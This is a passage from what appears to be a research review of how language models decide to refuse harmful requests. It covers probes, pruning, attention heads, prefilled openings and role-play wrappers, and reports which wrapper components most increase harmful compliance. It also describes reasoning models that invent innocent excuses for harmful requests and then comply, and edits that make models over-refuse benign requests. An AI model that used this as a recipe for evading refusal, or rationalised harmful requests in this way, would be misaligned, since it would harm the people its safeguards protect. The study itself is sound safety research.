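Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. Pruning random weights or the next-ranked ones did not have the same effect. The pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, explain their dangers and tell them apart from benign ones.

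When Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the four abilities, they found largely different sets of weights. Removing the weights for harmful responses left refusal intact, and vice versa. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. They treat it as stronger evidence that two abilities are separate than a one-way result, which could mean that one ability is more fragile.

The pruned models often refused even when the researchers only asked them to explain or detect harm. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer for them, both abilities were largely intact. Without that step, the refusals would have suggested that the models could no longer recognize harm. Studies of nested requests could also miss recognition that is still present, in their case because the model gives a harmful answer.

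The separation isn't perfect. Pruned models refused more benign requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice, so some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary, since a model with only those weights would not work. And a model that can identify harm when someone asks about it may not represent that harm while writing a story or completing code. Testing this requires measurements during the nested task.

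### Harm or wording?

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, and a probe could score well on most test sets by detecting those words alone. XSTest controls for this by contrasting unsafe requests with harmless ones that use dangerous-sounding vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A probe that detects only vocabulary will mark these harmless requests as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' group of refused harmless requests provides a similar control, because models tend to over-refuse requests that sound dangerous. At the last request token, this group clustered with the other harmless requests, so alarming words alone don't explain the clustering.

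A probe without such a control can easily mislead. Yeo and colleagues trained one on plain harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to jailbreaks that had succeeded. In Llama, it labelled 97% of them harmful, but a random baseline labelled 99% of them harmful, so the probe's result is not strong evidence that the model still recognised the harm. The probe may have been responding to harm, or it may have given the same label to almost anything unfamiliar.

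Punctuation is a less obvious problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. Following Zhao and colleagues, they used 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions to compute a harm direction for each run at the last token of the instruction. They then projected their test prompts onto it.

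In 71 of the 75 runs, the token that ended the prompt, such as a full stop or a question mark, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm scores. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, and difference in means picks up any such imbalance. In the other four runs, the ending token explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, and Chang and colleagues do not know what the direction measured there.

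In Zhao and colleagues' clustering, the last token of the request was the only position where both exceptional groups clustered by harm, and it is also where the request's ending should matter most. If the harmful requests in their data mostly lacked final punctuation and the harmless ones mostly had it, the endings could have produced some of the pattern. Repeating the clustering with matched endings would show whether they did.

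When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each ending token, the harm scores from different pretraining runs on the same data still correlated at 0.74 in 21 of the 25 datasets. Scores on the refusal direction correlated about as well, at 0.73 to 0.80. So the models share something beyond the effect of the ending token, though it could be topic or length instead of harm.

The interventions are better evidence of a harm signal, because a direction that encoded only punctuation should not change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Yeo and colleagues' harm features also tend to respond to the relevant words of a request, and the pruning experiments don't depend on any particular token. The ending-token result therefore casts more doubt on harm scores read at one position than on the idea that models have a harm signal.

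Chang and colleagues also compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs, testing whether the model with the higher score on a prompt was also more likely to refuse it. The correlation was 0.575 for refusal scores at the last prompt token, but never above 0.14 in absolute value for harm scores. The weak correlation for harm scores could mean that the harm signal is separate from behaviour, but it could also mean that the scores measure punctuation.

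### A test for harm that a model represents but does not act on

Explaining a harmful answer as a conversion failure requires four premises:

1. Harm is readable in the nested prompt.
2. The reading tracks harm and not wording.
3. Intervening on the signal changes the model's behaviour.
4. The model still fails to refuse.

The harmfulness signal has to be measured on the nested prompt itself, since a clear signal in the plain version is weak evidence about the wrapped one. The natural comparison is a harmless request in the same wrapper, as in the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues. When the wrapper comes only after the request, a reading over the request's words will succeed automatically because nothing there has changed, so only readings at later tokens can show whether the model carried the information forward.

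Testing whether a probe detects harm rather than wording requires harmless requests with alarming words, harmful requests in calm language, and similar lengths and endings in both sets. A probe that works on plain prompts also needs to be tested again on wrapped ones. Zhao and colleagues' exceptional groups control for vocabulary reasonably well, but whether endings affect the result is still an open question.

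To show that the signal affects behaviour, researchers have to weaken it and see refusal fall, or strengthen it and see refusal rise, with random changes of the same size as a control. They should do this on plain prompts first. Under a wrapper, the same intervention may do nothing because the wrapper has broken the link between the signal and refusal, so a null result there doesn't count against the premise. Zhao and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for plain requests, as do Yeo and colleagues.

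Evidence of a failure to refuse should show the same model refusing the plain request and then giving real harmful help when the request is nested. It has to come from complete replies, ideally several for each prompt.

Together, the premises separate the two kinds of failure, and a made-up example shows how. Suppose a plain request gets a harm score of 10 and a refusal score of 8, and the model refuses. Two wrappers both lead to a harmful answer:

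| Prompt | Harm score | Refusal score | Refusal score after restoring harm to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrapper A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrapper B | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Under wrapper A, the harm signal is nearly intact and restoring the rest of it does not bring back refusal. This is a conversion failure, in which the model does not turn the harm signal into refusal. Under wrapper B, most of the harm signal is missing and refusal returns when the researchers restore it, which makes it a recognition failure. The low probe score alone would not have established a recognition failure, because the probe might have stopped working in the new format.

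Real cases can fall between the two diagnoses. If a wrapper removes half of the harm signal, as successful jailbreaks of Gemma did with its harm features, it is useful to measure how much refusal returns when the signal is restored. If the measured signal tracks wording, or does not affect refusal even in plain prompts, the experiment supports neither diagnosis.

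## At which tokens and layers refusal is decided

Researchers have placed the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt, in the first part of the reply, and throughout generation. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were looking for different things. Some looked for tokens whose activations already show whether the model will refuse. Others looked for the point where an intervention changes the outcome most, or the point after which no intervention changes it.

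### The end of the prompt

A model processes the assistant-start tokens last before it replies, so they are an obvious place for a decision. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports how little room the residual stream has there. The measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If ten axes share the variance equally, the ratio is 10, and if one axis has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. At the template token where the model is about to answer, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four open models. At tokens in the text itself, it was above 33 in the three models compared. The ratio should be somewhat lower at the template token because that token is the same in every prompt, and only the information that attention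 brings to it can vary.

To find out what gets through this bottleneck, the paper's author, Reblitz-Richardson, used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment patched activations from one request into its partner in OLMo-3-7B and measured the shift along a refusal direction and along a moral-judgement direction. Narrower patches then covered only the top 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions that represent moral content:

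| Moral directions patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift in judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the shift in refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Patching more directions kept increasing the shift in judgement, but the shift in refusal stopped growing after three. Patching a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the shift in refusal, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions. So refusal in OLMo seems to depend on harm, and not on most of the moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. However, most of the shift in refusal came from outside both the harm direction and the moral directions. The evidence is also weak, because the one confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero. The experiment measured activations, in a model that refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in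 a related test.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Its refusal signal responded to moral content about as broadly as its judgement did (0.85 against 0.79), and refusal also seemed to be decided at an earlier layer. At layer 16, patching in harmful content raised the refusal signal, but patching it out had no consistent effect. Patching it out did lower the signal at layers 8 to 14, so part of the decision was apparently fixed by layer 16. In OLMo, the signal could still fall at layer 16. Both results fit the observation in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) that the refusal direction becomes stable in the middle layers and rarely appears in early ones.

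GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the clearest exception to refusal being decided at the end of the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with a supplied argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. When the supplied argument was that a harmful request was innocent, the model answered 6 of 10 requests that it normally refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are small, but they show that the outcome was not yet settled at the end of the prompt.

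### Heads that judge and heads that refuse

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that differ by a single word and identifies harm-detecting heads as those that attend more strongly when that word is harmful. It also identifies a separate group of heads that write along a refusal direction while the model is replying. These results describe what the heads do, but do not show how much the model's judgement depends on them.

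Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested that dependence in two models, using prompts laid out so that the model tends to continue the text instead of answering it. Harmful answers became more common when the researchers removed some attention heads, which they call safety heads, and rarer when they removed others, called continuation heads.

They then gave the models the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, in which a model should answer yes if a request is harmful. The table shows how many harmful requests each model identified:

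| Strength of the safety heads | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

Without its safety heads, Llama missed almost half of the harmful requests, so those heads help it recognize harm. Qwen recognized harm just as well without its safety heads. Amplifying them pushed its answers toward "no", as adding a refusal direction did for Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that those heads mainly carry out refusal. The Qwen result is less certain than the Llama one, though, because amplifying a head fivefold takes a model far from its normal state.

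Safety heads and continuation heads also compete. On AdvBench requests in this layout, Llama gave harmful answers 16.0% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads lowered that rate to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. A wrapper could therefore produce a harmful answer by strengthening the model's tendency to continue the text, without weakening its recognition of harm.

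MLPs seem to produce much of the refusal signal, using evidence of harm that attention gathers earlier. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that in all 36 model checkpoints tested, harm was easier to decode from what attention added to the residual stream than from what MLPs added. MLPs contributed more than attention to the refusal signal in all 18 instruction-tuned checkpoints. Patching early attention changed the final refusal signal, and restoring later MLP outputs undid more of that change than restoring later attention outputs did.

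*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the MLPs. It finds that their outputs point toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, and that attention accounts for most of the difference between the two. That comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores size, so it would miss an MLP whose output points the same way on both kinds of prompt but is much larger on harmful ones.

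Neither account implies that a small circuit handles refusal. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 attention heads to account for 80% of attention's refusal-specific contribution, and MLPs supplied 38% of everything written at the decision token.

### The first part of the reply

The idea that refusal depends on how the reply begins predates most of this work. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. If so, a model that doesn't refuse in those tokens will tend to keep answering.

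*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* fixes the opening of the model's reply in advance. With this opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3 of 100 harmful requests, down from all 100. A probe at the last prompt token still gave the harmful requests the model answered an average harm score of 0.975, against 0.055 for harmless requests. The fixed opening could not have lowered that score because it comes after the prompt. The result shows only that a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal.

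The author, Kwon, then tried to bring refusal back by adding vectors to the activations over different parts of the reply. One was the harm direction. The other was the average difference between the model's state when it refuses normally and its state after the fixed opening:

| Vector added | Part of the reply | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | First half | 42% |
| Harm direction | Second half, at double strength | 6% |
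| Harm direction | Whole reply | 41% |
| Refusing state | First half | 74% |
| Refusing state | Whole reply | 78% |

In the harm-direction tests, the reply consisted of the fixed opening and 18 generated tokens, and the "first half" covered the opening and about seven of those tokens. Adding the harm direction only to the generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals, so the addition had to cover the fixed opening too. In a closely related test, random directions of the same size restored about 14% on average, so part of the harm direction's effect was probably general disruption.

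The refusing state is a stronger intervention. A random vector of the same size restored no refusals, while the refusing state also worked on requests that Kwon had not used to compute it. In Phi-3-mini, the same procedure restored 69% of refusals. The state raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so its effect depended on the request. This suggests that it does more than promote refusal words, which was a concern because it comes partly from activations recorded while the model was writing refusals.

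A fixed opening appears to suppress refusals partly because the first generated tokens attend to it. When Kwon blocked that attention, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other prompt tokens was blocked instead, refusals were 1%. Blocking attention to the opening later in the reply had almost no effect.

The same test on the base model, which had no safety training, cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop. The opening therefore seems to affect later text mostly through ordinary text continuation, in which a model continues in the direction its text has already taken. If the opening worked by suppressing a safety mechanism, blocking it should have reduced harmful content far less in a model that had never been trained to refuse.

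Base models do refuse some harmful requests, however. In *SafeEvo* (2026), models with only pretraining refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests, and removing a circuit of under 1% of their parameters eliminated those refusals. Safety training also made some difference in Kwon's experiment. When blocking attention made compliance less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Most of the detailed tests used models of under 4 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter chat model still refused 24% of requests after the fixed opening, and blocking attention did not clearly increase refusals.

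### Throughout generation

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) argue in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* that refusal builds up as the model generates text. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Most of its layers have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few. The model refuses less reliably in Indian languages than in English, yet its harm directions for these languages were almost the same at layer 11 of 19 (cosine similarity 0.90).

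Kompella and Mahajan first added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and tracked the log-probability of refusal words through the remaining layers. The addition raised it by 1.70 at layer 10 and 1.62 at layer 12, but by only 0.62 at layer 14, and lowered it by 1.31 at the output. They describe the effect as decaying within about two layers, although in these figures most of the decline comes after layer 12.

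They then added the same direction at every generation step. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate comparison of layers, steering restored 93% of refusals at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

This is good evidence that the harm direction can cause refusal, but weaker evidence that the decision extends across the whole reply. The single injection was scored by word probabilities and the repeated one by complete replies, so the tests differed in more than repetition. The effect may also come mainly from the early steps, which repeated steering includes. In Kwon's experiments, treating the whole reply worked hardly better than treating the first half, and the same might be true of Sarvam. Stopping the injection partway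 through the reply would test this. Because Sarvam reasons before it answers, steering may also have changed its written reasoning, which then led to the refusal. Kompella and Mahajan ran a second model, but it does not reason, so their account of generation rests on Sarvam alone.

The measurements also separate early recognition of harm from late execution of refusal. The activation change accompanying refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer. There, experts pushed toward refusal and attention pushed against it. Halving the attention output turned 54% of harmful answers into refusals with little loss of fluency, so some of the model's failures to refuse came from late suppression of refusal.

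### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer. To test whether this text affects refusal, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each text. They scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. If a prompt had two reasoning texts, one always leading to a score of 0 and the other always to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but 0 among answers from the same text.

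Holding the reasoning constant reduced the variation in all four models tested, to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often stated whether it will refuse, so this result alone does not show where the decision formed. For 32 prompts on which different reasoning had led to different outcomes, the researchers therefore cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue from there. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

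Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

Reasoning can weaken a model's initial recognition that a request is harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models with extra training in subjects such as mathematics and coding. These models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of requests in a standard test, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In their reasoning, the models with extra training often wrapped the request in an innocent purpose, such as research or fiction, that the user had not given.

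In 102 such cases from one model, the reading along a perceived-harm direction fell by 2.9 after the sentence with the excuse, and the reading along a compliance direction rose by 3.1. When Yong and Bach had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, the readings barely changed (+0.1 and −0.2). When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. So they could recognize the harm, but the harm signal weakened while they worked on the task.

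The drop in the harm reading may partly reflect the words of the latest sentence. Kwon found that harm readings at the start of a reply fell even further when the fixed opening was an unrelated, harmless phrase. The steering results are stronger evidence, because raising the perceived-harm signal after the excuse brought refusals back. An excuse does not always lead to compliance. After the researchers added safety examples to the training data, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained an excuse.

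In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found what looks more like a conversion failure. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the models' reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high until the template tokens that close the reasoning, then dropped sharply. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

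A small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the probe's score at those closing tokens. Removing about 3% of the heads cut harmful responses to below 10%. The probe's training data paired refusals of harmful requests with normal answers to ordinary ones, so its high score during reasoning may reflect a harmful topic as much as an intention to refuse. The drop in harmful responses holds under either interpretation.

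Even an empty reasoning block can affect whether a model refuses. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend to the empty block a template inserts when reasoning is off. Removing these heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did.

### How the answers fit together

A simple calculation shows how the end of the prompt and the start of the reply can both seem decisive. The chance of refusal is a sum over all the ways the reply might open:

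P(refuse | prompt) = Σ P(opening | prompt) × P(refuse | prompt, opening)

Suppose a model opens its response to a plain request with a refusal 98% of the time, and always goes on to refuse when it does. After any other opening, it refuses 3% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 98%. If a wrapper lowers the chance of a refusal opening to 10%, the overall rate falls to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03, or about 13%, even though the model still refuses at the same rate after each type of opening.

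The model's internal state at the end of the prompt sets the probabilities of different openings for the response. Fixing the opening in advance bypasses this step, which is why refusals can drop sharply while the harm signal in the prompt stays the same. In a reasoning model, the opening includes all of the reasoning text, so whether the model refuses can stay undecided for much longer.

Most wrappers leave the model free to choose its first word. If an ordinary chat model then begins by complying, a failure has already occurred by the end of the prompt. It could be a recognition failure or a conversion failure. Kwon's results do not show which, because they concern a failure that starts after the prompt.

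The choice is less clear when the reply can begin neutrally, for example with a line of code or the first sentence of a story. The model can still refuse after that, when the reply may have made the harm easier to detect, as in the work of Chua and colleagues.

A model can also return to refusal well into a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that reinserting the assistant-start tokens partway through a reply reactivates refusal. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless replies much better than activations at the last ordinary token. So information about harm can remain available late in a reply, even though adding a harm direction to the later tokens did little in Kwon's experiment. The inserted tokens may prompt the model to decide again, as it does at the end of a prompt. This second decision may rest on stronger evidence than the first, because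 the model can also use the harmful text it has written.

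## Requests inside role-play

Role-play leaves the harmful request in plain words, so it is a good setting for studying conversion failure. In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the tokens of the request, but most of this difference had disappeared by the assistant-start tokens. Changing the activations at those later tokens could restore refusal. These results are consistent with a conversion failure, but the evidence is incomplete.

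### The comparison

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, and the requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each wrapper gives the model the role of an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a red team that simulates attacks, or an analyst of historical security breaches. A harmful request and its harmless counterpart go into the same wrapper, so the two prompts differ only in the request.

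The wrappers cut average refusal rates to 10.4% or less. The historical wrapper was the least effective, and three of the models still refused 13% to 21% of requests under it. Qwen3 refused no requests under any wrapper.

The researchers then split the harmful requests that a model refused without a wrapper into those it stopped refusing inside the wrapper and those it still refused. For Llama with the red-team wrapper on AdvBench, the two groups had 417 and 40 requests. The still-refused group sometimes had fewer than ten requests, and for Qwen3 it was empty.

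### Two scores

Both scores compare two differences in means. Let r be the average activation on plain harmful requests minus the average on their plain harmless counterparts. Let δ be the same difference when all the requests are inside the wrapper. The score measures how much of r is left in δ:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped difference is as strong along the original direction as the plain one, and 0 means it has no component along that direction.

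Suppose r = (2, 0) and δ = (0.3, 0.5). The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6 and the bottom is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, so the score is 0.15. The second coordinate of δ also separates harmful from harmless prompts, but it does not affect the score because the second coordinate of r is 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost all information about harm.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the score over the request span harmfulness retention, and the score at the assistant-start tokens refusal transfer. The second name promises more than the measurement delivers, because the score shows only how large a difference is at those tokens, not whether anything moved there from the request. These are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

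| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Harmfulness retention, refusal kept | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Harmfulness retention was about the same whether or not the model still refused, so a weaker harmfulness signal over the request can't explain why the role-play wrapper removed some refusals and not others. Refusal transfer, however, was two to three times higher where the model still refused. The first three models showed the same pattern on HarmBench, with refusal transfer of 0.35 to 0.40 where they still refused and 0.17 to 0.25 where they stopped refusing.

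The gap in refusal transfer is fairly robust. It remained when the researchers used a single reference for both groups, computed from separate requests, and when they excluded wrappers with few surviving refusals. The gap also appeared in Gemma, so the change of system message in the other models probably does not fully explain it.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, which was more resistant and still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests inside the red-team wrapper. When it switched from refusing to giving harmful help, harmfulness retention averaged 0.74 over all layers and refusal transfer averaged 0.07. Role-play prompts generated by other software produced similar scores in three of the smaller models.

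### What the scores leave open

The models still refused some requests after refusal transfer had fallen so far that less than a third of the original difference remained. Refusal also does not fail at a fixed level of transfer. The AdvBench requests that Llama stopped refusing under the historical wrapper had an average transfer of 0.26, higher than the 0.15 average for the five it still refused under the military wrapper.

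The score falls mostly because the wrapped difference gets shorter. On AdvBench, where refusal disappeared, the wrapped difference was 88% to 99% as long as the plain one over the request, but only 17% to 29% as long at the assistant-start tokens, where it also pointed in a somewhat different direction. In the example above, δ is about 29% as long as r and their cosine similarity is about 0.51, so the score is 0.29 × 0.51 ≈ 0.15.

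Some of this shrinkage may come from dilution rather than anything related to safety. The request is nearly all the text that the assistant-start tokens can attend to in a plain prompt, but only one part of a much longer text in a wrapped prompt, so any difference between two requests might shrink there. Comparing pairs of harmless requests on different topics, with and without the wrapper, would show how large this effect is. Dilution would not easily explain why refusal transfer differs between lost and surviving refusals inside the same wrapper.

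The score also cannot show which average moved. The difference would shrink if the wrapper made harmful requests look more innocent or harmless ones look more like attacks. The second is plausible because, when Llama answered harmless requests inside the red-team wrapper without its persona, a judge model labelled 31.4% of the answers as harmful help. Some of those labels may be errors, but the wrapper may also have led Llama to produce harmful content in response to harmless requests.

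High harmfulness retention is partly guaranteed, because the closing instructions come after the request and cannot affect the activations over its words. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request and can change those activations, but the harmful request is still worded differently from its harmless counterpart. Part of the difference in activations comes from this wording and would remain even if the wrapper had changed how the model interprets the request.

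### How the parts of a wrapper combine

To find out which parts of the wrappers matter, Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. They treated the system message in the same way throughout, which removes the main problem with the original comparison. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B over both test sets and all four wrappers:

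| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part raises the rate of harmful help much on its own. Adding the scenario to a plain request raises it by 5.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions raises it by 12.5. Adding both brings the rate to 65.8%, compared with the 31.8% expected if their effects simply added up. Adding a second part to any single one raises the rate by 25 to 47 points, and adding the third raises it by another 14 to 30.

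The persona adds only 3.7 points on a plain request but 31.2 points when the scenario is present, so testing each part separately would make the persona look harmless.

The closing instructions also seem to affect how usable the answers are. Prompts that combine a persona with a scenario are refused about as often as prompts that combine a scenario with closing instructions, but the second combination produces harmful help 15 percentage points more often. With the first, more of the answers are neither refusals nor harmful help.

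The judge marked about 16% of the labels in this experiment as uncertain (9,302 of 58,496, including those for Qwen3). Even if every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would each still increase harmful help when the other was present. It is less certain that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, because that excess could disappear under the same assumption.

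### Edits that restore refusal

The scores are correlational, so the researchers also edited activations at the assistant-start tokens. In what they call repair, they added r − δ, the part of the plain difference that the wrapper removed. With the earlier numbers, that is (2, 0) − (0.3, 0.5) = (1.7, −0.5).

With the best settings, repair brought refusal back to 100% in Llama for all four wrappers. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best results ranged from 71% to 100%, depending on the wrapper and the test set. Repair was much less consistent in Qwen3. On AdvBench, it restored nearly every refusal under the red-team and historical wrappers but almost none under the military one.

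In the opposite test, the researchers reduced the component along r in plain prompts. This stopped up to 96.8% of refusals in Qwen2.5 but lowered the refusal rate in Qwen3 by at most 6.4 percentage points on AdvBench. Many of the strongest results came from settings that reversed the component instead of only removing it, so they are weaker evidence that refusal depends on it.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they used to build them, then reported the best result across many layers and strengths. The repair direction also mixes harm with refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' direction does, so adding it can restore refusal even if the wrapper blocked no information about harm.

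### What the edits cost

A second set of edits used separate requests for building and testing, although earlier parts of the project had already used 230 of the 258 test pairs. For each part of the wrapper, the researchers took the average state without that part, subtracted the average state with it, and added a multiple of the result to prompts that contained the part. They applied the same vector to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the refusal rate, in prompts with the scenario and closing instructions but no persona:

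| Model | Undoing the scenario: harmful requests | Undoing the scenario: harmless requests | Undoing the closing instructions: harmful requests | Undoing the closing instructions: harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.6 | 87.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.9 | 0.3 | 37.5 | 6.9 |

Both edits made Gemma refuse more requests in general, and refusals of harmless requests rose more than refusals of harmful ones, so the edits would be useless as a defence. The closing-instructions edit was far more selective in Llama and Qwen3.

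We can learn more about the model from the selective results than from the repair results. The edit adds the same vector to every prompt, so the vector carries no information about which requests are harmful. If refusals rise mainly on harmful requests, the model must have retained some information that distinguishes them from harmless ones, and that information must have affected the answer once the edit weakened the wrapper's influence. We would expect this pattern from a conversion failure. But the information may not be a judgement of harm, because the paired requests also differ in wording.

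The effects also varied widely around the averages. Under the red-team wrapper, Llama's closing-instructions edit cut harmful help by 64.0 points at one layer, but under the military wrapper, the same kind of edit one layer earlier slightly increased it. With the persona present, most edits had much smaller effects, though undoing the scenario still cut harmful help in Gemma by 68.1 points.

Refusal rates alone give a misleading picture of how the scenario edit affected harmless requests. Before the edit, 81.8% of Gemma's answers to harmless requests in the military wrapper were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% were useful. After the edit, Gemma refused almost all of these requests, but about 44% of its replies contained useful help, such as a safe alternative. Because the wrapper had already spoiled most of the answers, this test can't show how the edit would affect a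 role-play that was working well.

### Attention heads and an MLP in Llama

To see which components carry these effects, Chowdhury and colleagues patched individual outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench requests in the red-team wrapper without its persona. They ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied outputs at the assistant-start tokens from the run without the scenario into the run with it.

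Patching heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15 (counting from 0) cut harmful help by 56.2 percentage points. Patching all the attention in that layer cut it by only 37.2 points, which suggests that other heads there have opposing effects. Two random groups of three heads did not reduce harmful help. A third random group, which happened to include head 7, reduced it by 37.2 points.

The closing instructions acted through different components. Patching the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful help by 33.3 points, and patching heads 4, 13 and 22 in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5. Both layers come before layer 16, which is consistent with the evidence in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that part of Llama-3.1-8B's decision is already fixed by then.

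Patching in the other direction had a much smaller effect. Copying the layer 15 heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful help by 20.5 points, and patching the layer 12 heads the same way raised it by 1.2 points. So these heads contribute to the scenario's effect but aren't enough to reproduce it.

The patches hardly changed refusals of harmless requests, while steering changed them much more. Each patch copies activations from a prompt containing the same request, and Llama refuses that prompt more often when the request is harmful. Patching may therefore do better only because it copies the start of a refusal, whereas steering adds the same vector to every prompt.

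One hypothesis was that the layer 15 heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Llama refused the sampled requests when told to carry them out, and often gave harmful help when told to analyse them. Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second cut harmful help by 44 to 59 points. However, copying them between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed harmful help, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. The heads respond to something in the instruction, but it may not be this distinction.

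The layer 10 MLP does not appear to work through the selected heads in layer 12. If it did, holding those heads at their original outputs should have weakened the effect of patching the MLP, but the effect did not change. Patching only the MLP cut harmful help by 40.6 points and patching only the heads cut it by 34.4, while patching both together cut it by 53.1, so their effects partly overlap. Each test used only 32 requests, and none identified a complete pathway from the wrapper to the answer.

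### Does role-play hide the harm?

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), seems to conflict with this account. It tested 25 kinds of jailbreak, including personas, fiction and formatting instructions, on four older chat models. In most of them, successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's perception of harm, which sounds like a recognition failure.

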